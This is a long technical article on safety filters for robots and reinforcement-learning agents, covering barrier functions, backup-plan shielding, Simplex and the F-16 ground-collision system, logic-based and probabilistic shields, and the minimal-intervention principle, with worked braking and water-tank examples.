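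In 2016, Ames and colleagues called the design of high-order barriers under actuator limits an open question. High-order constraints can also make a filter's commands change abruptly, so *Ensuring Safe and Smooth Control in Safety-Critical Systems* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2025) adds a component that smooths them. The paper's guarantee covers safety and actuator limits together, but assumes that some command satisfies all the constraints at every moment.

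High-order barriers can also handle a requirement about a future moment. The 2019 survey describes a simulated two-legged robot that must place each foot on a stepping stone. This requirement applies only at the end of the step, so the designers drew two circles and required the foot to stay inside one and outside the other throughout its swing. Any path that meets this condition ends on the stone, and the filter can enforce the condition from moment to moment.

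### Where the foresight sits

Like the switching filter, the quadratic program relies on lookahead computed beforehand. It uses only the present state, the proposed action and the current rates of change, because the term v²/(2a) in h already accounts for the distance needed to stop.

The 2019 survey describes a team of six robots that had to monitor an area for much longer than their simulated batteries would last. For each robot, one barrier was the energy in its battery minus both a reserve and the energy it would need to reach a charging station from its current position. Another prevented overcharging. The robots monitored the area, avoided two moving obstacles and went to recharge when necessary. Their controller could do this by solving a quadratic program only for the present moment, because the first barrier already accounted for the energy needed to reach a station.

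This arrangement depends on h being accurate. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes can deliver only 2.5 m/s². At 60 m and 20 m/s, the filter computes h = 20, but the car now needs 80 m to stop, so the true value is −20. With α(h) = 2h, every check would pass and the filter would approve full acceleration, even though the car is already certain to crash. The program cannot detect this error, so something else must compare the model with what the car actually does, as the quadrotor's additional check did.

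### Finding a barrier

The rule needs only a number and its rate of change, and researchers have adapted it to text generation. Finding a valid h is the difficult part. For simple machines, engineers can derive one by hand by choosing an evasive manoeuvre, such as full braking or a swerve, and defining h as the smallest margin the system would have during it. The 2019 survey gives conditions under which the result is a valid barrier that always permits the manoeuvre. The car's h comes from full braking. The 2016 paper derives a lane-keeping barrier of the same form, with sideways distance and speed in place of d and v.

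*Sum-of-squares* methods let a computer search for h. They require the equations of motion to be polynomials, and use the fact that a sum of squared polynomials is never negative. For the car, d − h = v²/10, which is a square, so h never exceeds d, and a car with h ≥ 0 cannot be in the wall. The computer searches for an h for which it can prove both this fact and the barrier condition in a similar way. In general, some of the unknown polynomials multiply each other, which standard solvers cannot handle directly, so the usual procedure fixes some of them, solves for the rest, and then swaps the two groups.

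Another approach learns h from data. Hsu and colleagues describe a method by Robey and co-authors that fits a barrier to expert demonstrations and then checks it at sampled states. Limits on how sharply the functions can change extend the check to the states in between. Other researchers train a neural network on examples of safe and unsafe states. Hsu and colleagues warn that filters relying on neural networks to judge safety provide no guarantee by themselves. They also find that existing ways of building barriers tend to work only for restricted classes of system and work poorly for complex robots that have many variables. Cohen, Molnar and Ames (2024), in *Safety-critical control for autonomous systems*, review a way around this, which builds the barrier for a complex robot from one for a much simpler model.

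Reachability provides the most general method. If the safety value function V is smooth, it is a control barrier function for the maximal safe set. The best avoidance action never decreases V, so the barrier condition always has a solution. The car's h is the V computed earlier. An engineer who can compute V can therefore keep the maximal safe set and replace the abrupt switch with a gradual limit.

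The 2019 survey describes an experiment that combined the two methods on a rebuilt Segway, a two-wheeled machine that falls over unless its motors keep balancing it. The filter had to keep the tilt within 15 degrees, using motors limited to 15 volts. The researchers computed the safe set in advance, because a barrier on the tilt alone would have ignored the other physical limits. They used a grid of 75 × 75 × 75 points covering speed, tilt and rate of tilt, and fitted a polynomial to the resulting set. On board, the filter computed each action in 0.4 milliseconds on average.

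They then had the task policy follow a swaying motion that exceeded the tilt limit. The Segway stayed within the limit only when the filter was on. When someone kicked the machine, it stayed upright with the filter and fell over without it. A fitted polynomial may not satisfy the barrier condition everywhere, so the experiment is good evidence for the method but doesn't prove that this Segway can never fall.

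## Keeping an escape route: backup plans checked at run time

Value functions and barrier functions rely mostly on predictions made before the machine moves, and for a complicated machine they may be impossible to compute. A filter can instead simulate its fallback policy while the machine is running. Before allowing an action, it checks that the fallback could still bring the system to a *known safe end state*, where the system can remain indefinitely. A car can stand still in front of the wall, and a quadrotor can hover. Aeroplanes cannot stop in flight, but Hobbs and colleagues note that they can fly safe holding circles, and that spacecraft can enter safe orbits.

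The simulation starts only from the machine's current state, whereas a value function has to cover every state the machine might be in. The simulation can also include an obstacle that the sensors have just detected.

### Model predictive shielding

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, describes a simple version for robots that run learned policies. In each control cycle, the filter does the following:

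1. It takes the action that the task policy proposes and uses the model to predict the next state.
2. From that predicted state, it simulates the fallback policy for up to N steps.
3. If the simulation reaches a known safe end state without entering the failure set, the predicted state is *recoverable*, and the proposed action goes ahead.
4. If the simulation enters the failure set, or N steps pass without reaching a safe end state, the filter applies the fallback's action instead.

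Computing time grows in proportion to N. If the computer runs out of time, the filter can treat the predicted state as unrecoverable and use the fallback.

The safety proof restates the earlier reasoning about the braking car as an induction. From a recoverable state, a proposed action that passes the check leads to another recoverable state. If the action fails the check, the filter applies the fallback, and the next state is also recoverable because it lies on the fallback's path to a safe end state. The same argument applies to each later state, so a machine that starts in a safe end state never enters the failure set, even though each simulation covers a limited time.

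Suppose the car is coasting at 20 m/s, 80 m from the wall, and its filter runs every half-second. The task policy always proposes to keep coasting, which moves the car 10 m per cycle. The fallback brakes at 3 m/s² and needs 66.7 m to stop. At 80 m, the filter predicts that coasting will leave the car 70 m from the wall, where the fallback could still stop it with 3.3 m to spare, so the car coasts. At 70 m, coasting would leave only 60 m, which is too short for the fallback to stop, so the filter brakes. With a fallback that brakes at 5 m/s², the car needs only 40 m to stop, so the filter lets it coast until it is 40 m away, and braking then stops it just at the wall.

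The filter can return control before the car has stopped. With the weaker fallback, nine cycles of braking bring the car to 6.5 m/s at 10.4 m from the wall. After another half-second of coasting, the car would be 7.1 m from the wall and would need 7.0 m to stop, so the filter lets it coast again. Hobbs and colleagues call this an *unlatched* filter. A *latched* filter keeps control until a separate release condition holds.

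### What a poor fallback costs

Both fallbacks stop the car before it hits the wall, but the weaker one makes the filter intervene 30 m earlier. It also lowers the speeds the filter can allow. At 60 m from the wall, the maximum is 19 m/s with the weaker fallback and 24.5 m/s with the stronger one.

A poor fallback reduces the task policy's freedom but not its safety, because the filter relies on the fallback only after a simulation has shown that it works. Designers can therefore use a fallback that hasn't been verified in advance, such as a neural network. Hsu and colleagues point out that model predictive shielding becomes the least-restrictive filter when the fallback is the best avoidance policy and the end states are the maximal safe set.

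Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart with a pole balanced on it. The task policy, a small neural network, had to drive the cart to the right while keeping the pole within about 9 degrees of upright. In one version of the filter, the fallback could only hold the pole steady once it was nearly upright and still, and the cart hardly moved. Adding a second neural network, trained to bring a moving cart back to balance, let the cart travel further, though not as far as without a filter.

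The unfiltered policy was safe in runs of 200 steps, the length used in training. In runs of 1,000 steps, it left the pole outside the permitted angle almost all the time, while both filtered versions kept the pole within that angle throughout. Bastani used an approximate model to verify the region where the pole could be held steady, so the formal guarantee doesn't strictly apply to this test.

A designer can also provide several fallbacks. Hobbs and colleagues mention ground-avoidance designs for small drones and cargo aircraft with three or more escape manoeuvres. Such a filter can wait to intervene until the last manoeuvre is about to stop working.

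### Switching later, or changing the action less

Model predictive shielding can interrupt a task that was going safely. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) simulated a car in a clear motorway lane. Its fallback was to move to an empty lane further over, with another vehicle travelling in the lane between. Model predictive shielding checked only whether the fallback would work after one more step, so it made the lane change even though driving straight on would have been safe.

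A method called *gatekeeper* avoids this by simulating the task policy for various periods, each followed by the fallback, and choosing the longest period that leads to a safe end state. In the motorway simulation, it found that the car could drive on for six seconds and still change lanes afterwards. Kim and colleagues prove that model predictive shielding is the special case in which gatekeeper considers switching only after one step. Gatekeeper therefore accepts the task policy's action wherever model predictive shielding would, and sometimes elsewhere. This makes no difference for the car approaching the wall, because if braking after one more step is too late, so is braking after several.

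*Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (2025) explains how gatekeeper maintains its guarantee between searches. Gatekeeper stores the last plan that passed the check, including the switch to the fallback. If no new plan passes, the robot continues with the stored one.

*Backup control barrier functions* instead record the smallest margin along the fallback's simulated path and use it as the barrier function h in the quadratic program. This automates deriving a barrier from an evasive manoeuvre, which would otherwise be done by hand. The filter can output an action other than the fallback's.

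Kim and colleagues also simulated a robot trying to reach the end of a corridor. An obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through it at twice the robot's top speed, and the robot's fallback was to hide in a side pocket. The table gives averages over five trials of each scenario.

| Filter | Corridor: time task policy left alone | Corridor: goal reached | Motorway: time task policy left alone | Computing time, corridor / motorway |
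|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 28.8% | No | 60.8% | 10.3 / 27.9 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% | 1.3 / 2.6 ms |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% | 10.9 / 3.6 ms |

In the corridor, the robot using gatekeeper hid during the obstacle's first pass and then went to the goal. The other two filters kept sending the robot back to the pocket. Running gatekeeper's simulations in parallel reduced its computation time in the corridor to 1.3 ms. However, gatekeeper had to predict the task policy's behaviour for up to ten seconds, while model predictive shielding needs only the policy's next action. Predicting that far ahead is easy when the policy is a simple controller, as in these simulations, but much harder when it is a human driver.

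A *predictive safety filter* computes a new plan in every cycle instead of relying on a fixed fallback. An optimiser looks for a sequence of actions that avoids the failure set and ends in a known safe set, keeping the first action as close as possible to the proposal. The filter applies that first action and plans again. If it later finds no solution, it can follow the rest of the last successful plan. Suppose the car is 45 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and the task policy proposes coasting. Model predictive shielding with the stronger fallback would brake at 5 m/s². A predictive filter would brake at only about 2.4 m/s² for the next half-second, just enough to keep a full stop possible.

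The optimisation can be slow for machines with many variables. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) also warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that small departures from the model can make the filter fail. They add a relaxed version of the optimisation problem that always has a solution and guides the system back to states where the original problem can be solved.

### When the prediction is uncertain

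A simulated escape is only as reliable as the model used to simulate it. Hobbs and colleagues note that errors tend to grow with the length of the simulated path. Engineers can shorten the path by computing a larger set of safe end states beforehand, but this brings back some of the difficulty the simulation was meant to avoid.

A robust filter simulates every path the assumed disturbances could produce, and all of them must reach a safe end state. On the uncertain road from the earlier example, it takes over from the coasting car at 50 m instead of 40 m. If engineers don't have a good model, the system can learn one from data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) combines a learned model with a probabilistic guarantee, but it still assumes someone has supplied a backup controller and a set of states in which that controller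 is safe.

The surroundings may be unknown too. Hsu and colleagues describe a robot that treats every unexplored part of a building as a possible obstacle and always keeps enough room to stop within the space it has seen. Discovering more free space can never invalidate an earlier check. The guarantee assumes nothing else moves, so it would not cover a person who steps into the robot's path.

### Does every filter need a fallback?

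Hsu and colleagues' general theorem starts from a fallback policy π and a monitor Δ, which assigns a number to each combination of the robot's information η and an action u. Whenever Δ(η, u) ≥ 0, two conditions must hold:

- The information η rules out the possibility that the system is already in the failure set.
- After action u, the fallback can keep the system out of the failure set for ever, whatever the disturbance does within its bound.

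A monitor may still reject actions that are in fact safe. The theorem's other requirement concerns the filter's output, φ(η, u). If the fallback's own action passes the monitor, the output must pass as well, whatever the task policy proposes:

Δ(η, π(η)) ≥ 0 implies Δ(η, φ(η, u)) ≥ 0 for every u

The theorem states that if the fallback's action passes at the start, the system will never enter the failure set under any task policy.

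Read literally, these conditions leave a gap. After an action passes, the fallback will work from the next state, but an overcautious monitor might reject the fallback's action there. The requirement on φ would then no longer apply, and the filter could output anything. Applying the fallback whenever the monitor rejects the proposal prevents this, and model predictive shielding does so by design. Defaulting to full braking solved the same problem for the car whose quadratic program had no solution.

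Hsu and colleagues also remark that every safety filter can be viewed as relying on a fallback policy. The theorem doesn't prove this, because it shows only that filters built in this way are safe. In their supporting examples, the fallback is the best avoidance policy for a reachability filter and the action that makes h rise fastest for a barrier filter.

A short argument supports the general claim, at least for filters whose output depends only on the current state and the proposed action. Suppose a filter keeps the car safe under every task policy, including one that always outputs full throttle. Combining the filter with that task policy gives a policy that avoids the wall, so the combination can serve as the fallback even if nobody designed it as one.

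### From Simplex to the F-16

Engineers paired complicated controllers with simple, trusted ones before neural networks became common in robotics. In the *Simplex architecture*, a form of run-time assurance, a monitor watches for an approaching safety violation and a switch passes control from the main controller to a backup. Hobbs and colleagues describe two views about what engineers must verify. In the first, engineers must thoroughly verify the backup, the monitor and the switch so that they can use a main controller they could not certify by itself. In the second, they may use an unverified backup if the system simulates each escape before relying on it. The standards organisation ASTM originally based its standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft on Simplex.

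The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, applies the same idea to a human pilot. It is meant to stop pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Lockheed Martin developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, and flight tests of the version that entered service began in 2009. The Air Force started fitting it to F-16s in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in such crashes in the last two months of that year, and that the system saved two others within four months of its introduction.

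Auto GCAS has one escape manoeuvre, which is to roll the wings level and pull up at five times the force of gravity. It predicts the path of this manoeuvre from the aircraft's position, motion and performance, and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the path would come within a safety buffer around the terrain, the system takes over. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground. This end state is less safe than a parked car's, because an aircraft that clears one hill may still be heading for another.

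Pilots would probably switch the system off if it intervened too early. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured the *time available*, how much longer the pilot could have waited before a recovery would scrape the ground. They concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds available, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

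The developers ranked "do no harm" first among the system's requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. Under the first, Auto GCAS must stay inactive during aerial refuelling, at very low speeds or when a system it depends on has failed. A faulty navigation unit could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Under the second, it must not activate during landings, and the pilot can reduce its safety buffer or turn it off. Hobbs and colleagues report that this ordering was critical to the system's acceptance. The ordering also means that Auto GCAS does not meet the theorem's conditions, because the task policy, here the pilot, can disable the filter.

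The May 2016 rescue shows why the system needs the authority to act as well as to warn. As the unconscious student's aircraft fell, his instructor radioed him to recover three times, at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. The cockpit gave an altitude warning just above 11,000 feet and a command to pull up at around 8,000. The aircraft was falling at an average of more than 900 feet a second, or at least 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the instructor's third call. According to Lockheed Martin, the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) reported the event as the fourth confirmed save.

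AFRL's undated summary, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, gives the highest official count, 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. AFRL had earlier reported 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. Lockheed Martin claims a higher count of 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. AFRL also says the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes of this kind, but a count of saves cannot confirm that figure because it omits the crashes the system failed to prevent.

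## Shields for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a task by trial and error. At each step it observes its environment, chooses an action and receives a number as a reward. Over many trials it adjusts its policy to collect more total reward. The agent finds out that an action is fatal by trying it. A penalty for crashing can teach a simulated car to avoid walls, but a real car may be destroyed in its first crash.

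The learning quadrotor avoided this problem because its filter came from equations of motion. Many learning problems have no such equations, and their safety rules may concern sequences of events, such as a rule that a valve, once closed, must stay closed for three seconds. A *shield* is a safety filter that a computer constructs from a finite model of the environment and rules written in formal logic.

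### Rules and a rough model

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain the method with a hot-water tank. The agent controls the valve that fills the 100-litre tank. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in an unknown way, so the agent has to learn which levels keep energy use low. The safety rules are known in advance. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each change the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

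The designers write these rules in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step", and X means "at the next step". With one step per second, the rules are:

- G(level > 0)
- G(level < 100)
- G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
- G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

Under the third rule, if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. All four rules are *safety specifications*, meaning that any violation happens at a definite step and cannot be undone later. "The tank will eventually be full" is not a safety specification, because no finite stretch of time can violate it.

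An algorithm translates the rules into a finite automaton, a simple machine that keeps track of what the rules depend on, such as how long the valve has kept its current setting. The designers also supply an *abstraction*, a simplified model with finitely many states. In the tank's abstraction, users draw between 0 and 1 litre a second, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2. The level therefore rises by 0 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 when it is closed. The abstraction gives no probabilities and omits the heater, which does not affect safety, but it must include everything the real tank can do.

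### The safety game

The automaton and the abstraction together define a *safety game* between the system and its environment. Each game state combines a state of the automaton with a state of the abstraction. The environment chooses any change in level that the abstraction allows, and the system chooses the valve setting. The system loses if it breaks a rule. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the system can always avoid losing, and it is the maximal safe set for this model.

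A smaller tank makes the game easy to solve by hand. Suppose the tank holds 10 litres and the level is always a whole number, so levels 1 to 9 are safe and levels 0 and 10 are failures. A state consists of the level, the valve setting, and the number of seconds (0, 1 or 2) for which the valve must still keep that setting. This gives 54 states that break no rule. The computer works backwards from the failures:

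1. It marks the states from which the environment can force a failure in the next second. If the valve must stay closed, level 1 is lost because the tank may run dry. If the valve must stay open, levels 8 and 9 are lost because the tank may gain 2 litres. This marks six states.
2. It marks the states in which every available action might lead to a marked state. If the valve must stay closed for two more seconds, level 2 is lost. If it must stay open for two more seconds, levels 6 and 7 are lost. This marks three more.
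3. It repeats the search and finds no others, so the remaining 45 states are the winning region.

The shield blocks every action that might lead out of this region. The table covers the states in which the valve can change.

| Valve now | Level in litres | What the shield blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1 | Staying closed |
| Closed | 2–3 | Nothing |
| Closed | 4–9 | Opening |
| Open | 1–3 | Closing |
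| Open | 4–7 | Nothing |
| Open | 8–9 | Staying open |

At 4 litres the tank is less than half full, but the shield already blocks opening the valve, because up to 6 litres could flow in before the valve may close again. For the 100-litre tank, the game has 602 states, and the shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield built this way enforces the rules in any environment the abstraction covers, and that it blocks an action only if some such environment could then force a violation. The shield is therefore a least-restrictive filter for the abstraction, but a cruder abstraction makes it block more.

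Suppose the small tank springs a leak and loses 2 litres a second. Closing the valve at 4 litres, which the shield permits, would then empty the tank in two seconds. The shield only has to work in environments that match its model, so the game treats any departure from the abstraction as a win for the system. Taken literally, this rule lets the shield permit every action once it observes something the model had ruled out. The quadrotor's additional check instead handed control to the fallback, which seems the better default for a real machine.

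### Before or after the agent

A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. When the small tank's valve is closed at 5 litres, the list contains only "stay closed". A *post-posed* shield acts after the agent has chosen and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. It also works with a finished policy that was not designed for a shield. The agent can submit a ranking of several actions, and the shield then carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

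With a post-posed shield, the designer must decide how to score a proposed action that the shield blocked. Suppose the agent proposes opening the valve at 5 litres and the shield keeps it closed. The designer can penalise the proposal or give it the reward earned by keeping the valve closed. Under the second option, the agent has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. Even penalties do not guarantee that it will stop, so the shield has to remain in place after training.

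The shield and the environment together form a single environment for the learning algorithm, the *filtered environment*. Algorithms that converge on an optimal policy in ordinary environments therefore also converge in this one, provided that the agent can observe the shield's state and the shield chooses replacement actions in a fixed way.

### What the first experiments found

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in five simulated settings.

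| Setting | Safety rule | Time to build shield | Result with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 grid | Avoid walls; spend at most two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | No violations, faster learning |
| 15 × 9 grid | Avoid walls and a moving opponent | 0.6 s | No violations, faster learning |
| Car circling a block | Avoid walls | 2 s | No crashes; the unshielded car was still crashing at the end |
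| *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game | Surface before oxygen runs out, but not needlessly | Not reported | No violations, similar score |
| Water tank | The four rules above | Under 1 s | Optimal policy reached sooner |

Part of the faster learning in the grids came from the rankings. If an agent ranked three actions and all were unsafe, it could learn about those three and the replacement in a single step. Penalties did not always help. In the larger grid, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best route. In the smaller grid, an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the highest reward.

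The settings favoured the method because the designers knew each world's rules and could give the grid shields exact models. The *Seaquest* agent learned from screen images, but its shield read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. A real submarine would need reliable sensors for all three. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback is that somebody must supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. They consider this unavoidable wherever safe actions depend on the state of the environment. Developers who write enforcement rules for language-model agents face the same requirement.

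### When some risk is unavoidable

The shields described so far block any action that might lead to failure, however improbable. If every action carries a small risk, the winning region is empty. A *probabilistic shield* uses a model that assigns a probability to each outcome and blocks only actions whose risk is too high.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, use a rule of this kind. Let r(a) be the probability of failure within the next k steps if the agent takes action a and then behaves as safely as possible. Let r* be the lowest such probability among the available actions. The shield permits a when

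δ · r(a) ≤ r*

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, only the safest actions pass. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has something to do. A designer can instead set an absolute limit on r(a) and let the shield fall back on the safest action when nothing meets it.

Neither rule limits the risk of a whole run, because r(a) assumes that the agent will act safely after the present step, which it may not do. Suppose a delivery robot must pass three crossings, and its owner accepts a 20% risk of a crash over the whole trip. At each of the first two crossings, the robot can take a short cut with a 10% risk or a detour with none. The third has an unavoidable 10% risk. At the first crossing, the shield assumes that the robot will take the next detour, so it computes the risk of the short cut as 1 −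 0.9², or 19%, and permits it. At the second crossing, it computes 19% again and permits that short cut too. A robot that takes both has a 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, risk of crashing. With ten short cuts before the unavoidable crossing, every check would still give 19%, but a robot that took them all would crash 69% of the time.

The three-crossing example follows a small model in Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities.) A shield could fix the problem by remembering the first short cut and blocking the second. Keeping a record of past risk does not solve the problem in general, however, because Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can always have both of these properties:

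- Every policy, once shielded, keeps the probability of failure over the whole run within the limit.
- Every policy that already keeps within the limit passes through unchanged.

The proof uses a case like this. A coin toss sends a robot to either a north bridge or a south bridge. At each bridge, it can cross slowly, which is safe, or fast, which always ends in a crash. The probability of a crash must not exceed 50%. A policy that crosses fast at either bridge alone crashes half the time, which is within the limit. A policy that crosses fast at both always crashes.

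Suppose the robot is at the north bridge and proposes to cross fast. If the shield blocks this, it may be interfering with an acceptable policy. If it permits this, it must block fast crossings at the south bridge to keep the reckless policy within the limit, which interferes with the other acceptable policy. The shield has information only about the bridge the robot has reached, not about what the robot would have done at the other. Heck and colleagues extend the argument to every limit strictly between 0 and 1. At a limit of 0, the original shield has both properties.

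The least-restrictive ideal therefore only partly applies once designers accept some probability of failure. The proof would not apply to a shield that could read the agent's whole policy, but designers want shields largely for policies that nobody can inspect.

### Keeping a whole run within its limit

Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. An *optimistic* shield keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken and assumes the safest behaviour on every path the agent did not take. It would block the delivery robot's second short cut but permit fast crossings at both bridges. A *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst behaviour on the other paths. It keeps every policy within the limit, but in their tests it permitted no more than the original shield.

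A third design starts with the original shield and adds exceptions from a log of past runs. It accepts each exception only if the worst policy the shield would then permit stays within the limit. At the bridges, it would accept whichever fast crossing came first in the log and refuse the other. The shield can also collect exceptions while the agent operates, as long as it adds them only between runs. If it added them during a run, it could permit a fast crossing at whichever bridge the robot reached.

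The team compared these shields with a threshold rule that allows any action whose risk is within a fixed amount of the safest action's. The table shows two of their simulated tasks, managing a device's power and delivering goods by drone. In each, the agent pursues reward and disregards safety.

| Shield | Power task, limit 1%: failure | Actions permitted | Drone task, limit 20%: failure | Actions permitted |
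|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | All | 24.0% | All |
| Threshold on each step | 47.9% | Nearly all | 24.0% | Nearly all |
| Original | 0% | 77.1% | 0% | 20.7% |
| Exceptions from a log | 1.0% | 79.2% | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Exceptions added between runs | 1.0% | 79.0% | 16.0% | 53.8% |

In both tasks, the threshold rule had no measurable effect on safety. In many of the other tasks, it behaved either like no shield or like the original shield, which suggests that the threshold is hard to set well. The shields with exceptions stayed within their limits, and in the drone task they gave the agent much more freedom than the original shield did. However, Heck and colleagues assume that the probabilities are fully known, and their largest model has about 87,000 states.

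### Computing the shield while the agent runs

Analysing every state in advance can take too long. Könighofer and colleagues cite an earlier shield for a comparable problem that looked 10 steps ahead and took about six hours to compute. Their online shield analyses only the states the agent could soon reach, and does so while the agent is travelling to its next decision point.

The shield was tested on a two-player version of Snake in which each snake chooses a direction at every junction. While the snake moved along a corridor, the shield estimated the collision risk of each turn at the next junction. Calculating the risk 17 steps ahead took less than a second even in the slowest case, but the time rose exponentially with the number of steps. In 100 test games each, a simple learning agent with the shield won 96 and another, trained and tested without it, won 54.

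Like the car that predicted only one second ahead, the shield may detect a danger too late, so Könighofer and colleagues recommend that it look further ahead than the next decision. Its computing time also has no upper bound, so the agent must be able to wait for the answer.

The same team tested whether an agent learns to be safe while a shield protects it. They trained a more advanced agent with a reward that encouraged it to cut off its opponent, then had each trained policy play 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without.

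| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Shield, with a penalty for each blocked action | 776 | 919 |

The shielded agent performed better than the unshielded one during training, but worse once the shield was removed. It had learned to play in an environment where reckless moves had no bad consequences because the shield blocked them. Penalties for blocked actions only partly corrected this. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties may have come too long before the collisions they were meant to prevent. In this experiment, the agent did not learn to look ahead as the shield did, so removing the shield removed much of the protection.

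### Changing rules and limited sight

A robot in an unfamiliar building discovers new obstacles as it moves, and each one changes the safety specification. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) divide the area around the robot into cells, with 400 in the coarsest grid. Preparing a shield for every possible arrangement of obstacles on that grid would require 2⁴⁰⁰ shields, so they prepare one for each cell and combine the shields for the occupied cells at run time.

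To combine the relevant shields, the computer keeps only the actions that all of them permit. This can leave dead ends, for example where one shield permits only a left turn and another only a right turn. The computer removes these with the same backward search as in the safety game. In simulation, this was up to five times faster than computing a shield from scratch. Each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. The simulated robot acts every tenth of a second, so the slower updates would come too late for a real robot acting at that rate.

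The robot also has limited sight, a simple case of *partial observation*, where the shield does not know the full state. The shield must then choose an action that is safe in every state consistent with its observations. Suppose the small tank's valve is closed and free to change, and a gauge accurate to within 2 litres reads 3. The level could be anything from 1 to 5. Keeping the valve closed is unsafe at level 1, and opening it is unsafe at levels 4 and 5, so no action is safe at all five levels. With a gauge accurate to within 1 litre, the level would be between 2 and 4, and the shield could keep the valve closed.

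Corsi and colleagues treat everything the robot cannot see as an obstacle, as in the earlier example of a robot exploring a building. When a new obstacle comes into view, the latest shield may still have no safe action at the robot's position. The robot then keeps using its previous shield, which relies only on space it has already seen, until a newer one covers its position. Corsi and colleagues prove that this always leaves the robot a safe action if obstacles do not move. The proof does not guarantee that the robot will make progress, and in some simulations it stayed safe but got stuck.

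## How much to intervene: the minimal-intervention principle

Many different filters can satisfy the safety proofs described so far. A filter that stops a car 500 m from a wall is as safe as one that stops it just in front of it. Most designers choose among such filters by the *minimal-intervention principle*, which is to change the task policy's actions only as much as safety requires.

A filter that reacts only to danger needs no information about the task, so the same filter can serve a learning algorithm, a finished controller or a person. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such filters with assistance systems that must know an operator's policy in advance and work less reliably across operators with different aims and skills. Operators are also more likely to leave an unobtrusive filter switched on, which is why the developers of Auto GCAS ranked non-interference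 above preventing collisions. *Safety with Agency* mentions lane-keeping systems that reduce lane departures but bounce the car between the markings, and some drivers switch these systems off.

### What "least" can mean

Suppose the car is 80 m from the wall and moving toward it at 20 m/s, and its task policy always proposes to coast. A late filter lets the car coast until it is 40 m away, then brakes at 5 m/s². An early filter brakes at 2.5 m/s² from the start. Both stop the car just at the wall.

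| Measure | Late filter | Early filter |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent overriding the task policy | 4 s | 8 s |
| Largest change to an action | 5 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| Squared change, added up over the run | 100 | 50 |
| Time taken to reach the wall | 6 s | 8 s |

The late filter intervenes for less time and gets the car to its destination sooner. The early filter makes smaller changes, and when engineers square the changes so that large ones count for more, its total is half as large. Which filter harms task performance less depends on the task. An urgent delivery favours late braking, and a passenger standing in the aisle of a bus favours early braking. A designer who doesn't know the task has no basis for choosing between them.

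A least-restrictive filter does not reduce the attainable task performance, but this result is about the best task policy for the filtered environment. That policy would brake early by itself if a smooth ride mattered. The result doesn't apply to a fixed policy that always coasts.

In *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the total squared change a filter makes to actions over a run. They train a neural network to estimate, for each state, how much correction a barrier filter will still have to make. Their filter may then change an action that already satisfies the barrier condition if the network predicts that a small change now will avoid larger ones later. The barrier condition remains a hard constraint, so a bad estimate can make the filter inefficient but not unsafe.

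In simulation, a quadrotor flew around two spherical obstacles from 100 starting points not used in training. The new filter roughly halved the average total compared with an ordinary barrier filter. But the network's estimate applies to only one task policy, so a new policy would need a new estimate. The filter therefore loses some of the independence from the task that made minimal intervention attractive.

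### The cost of waiting

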